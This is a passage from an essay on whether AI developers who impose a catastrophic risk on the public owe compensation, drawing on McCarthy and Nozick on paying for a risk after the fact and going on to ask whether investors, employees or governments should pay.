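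A developer must also not assume that the benefits that justify a risk compensate everyone exposed to it. In McCarthy's example, a man takes a small amount of his neighbour's medicine to save his own life while the neighbour is on holiday. He does nothing wrong, but he still owes the neighbour for the medicine. Likewise, if cures for other people justified the risk to the farmer, the developer could still owe her something. If it claims that her own benefits compensate her, it has to show that she will receive them.

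### Whether payment can buy permission

At $10 million a life, a one in six chance of death is worth about $1.7 million. If the roulette player left her housemate $2 million, the housemate might be delighted but could still object to having been put at risk. McCarthy thinks some risks are so great that no amount of good makes them permissible, outside special cases such as self-defence. If a 10% chance of killing everyone is one of them, a payment can make amends for last year's risk without giving the company permission to continue.

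Nozick gives several reasons against letting people do anything they can compensate others for. People would live in fear, including many who would never receive any money. It would also be unfair to the person who receives the payment. Suppose a developer would pay up to $1,000 to expose the farmer to some small risk, and she would accept as little as $10. If they negotiated, she might get several hundred dollars. If the developer instead imposed the risk first and paid her $10 afterwards, it would keep almost the whole gain. Nozick calls the amount they would have agreed on "market compensation", and says negotiating is the best way to discover it.

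Developers could hardly negotiate with eight billion people, and Nozick is more willing to accept compensation afterwards when getting consent first would be impossible or extremely expensive. But he excludes acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated, which surely include imposing a 10% chance of death. He adds that a small enough chance may cause no fear, so compensation afterwards might be acceptable for a risk of 1 in a million. Compensation is therefore most useful for risks that developers could come close to justifying without it.

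### Who should pay

Handfield and Pisciotta describe a rule under which people pay for an injury in proportion to how much they contributed to the risk of it. Ex ante compensation could be divided in the same way. But in the earlier example of five companies, payments based on each company's marginal risk would cover only a quarter of the total, so the companies would have to share the rest as a group. Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to use liability to charge a leading laboratory for what its rivals do because of the race. This limit on liability is sensible because courts would struggle to trace such effects, but a company that sped up the race may still owe more than an equal share.

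Investors profit from the risk and can lose no more than they paid for their shares. A levy on company profits or on new shares would make them contribute, although early investors could escape it by selling before it began. Employees have also gained, through salary and stock. A senior researcher who chose to make models more capable seems to owe more than a receptionist or someone who joined to make models safer.

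Forlini (2026), citing Axios, reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. She thinks this shielded him from the charge that he stood to make millions from the company while telling others not to. It also meant he no longer profited from work he had come to think irresponsible. But it did nothing directly for the people at risk, and if the shares returned to the company, its other shareholders gained. He could have sold the shares later and given the proceeds to independent safety research, but until then he would have had a financial interest in Anthropic's success while criticising it.

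Forlini and other journalists also complained that Coxon published no documents, named no dangerous projects and proposed no legislation. He had stopped doing the work and warned the public in general terms, but had given people little they could act on. Specific information from someone in his position might help the farmer more than his shares would, although confidentiality agreements can limit what former employees may publish.

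Governments are best placed to collect the money, since they can tax every developer in their territory at the same rate. They should take it from the industry's profits rather than from general taxation. Otherwise taxpayers who never chose the risk would help pay for their own compensation. A government that has encouraged frontier development might also owe a contribution, but that money would come from the same taxpayers.

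Sending money abroad is the harder step. Voters who support an American or British AI dividend may not want to share it with eight billion people, and Ghana can't tax the profits of companies based in California. The farmer's compensation would depend on the goodwill of governments she can't vote for, unless those governments bound themselves by treaty to pay people outside their borders.
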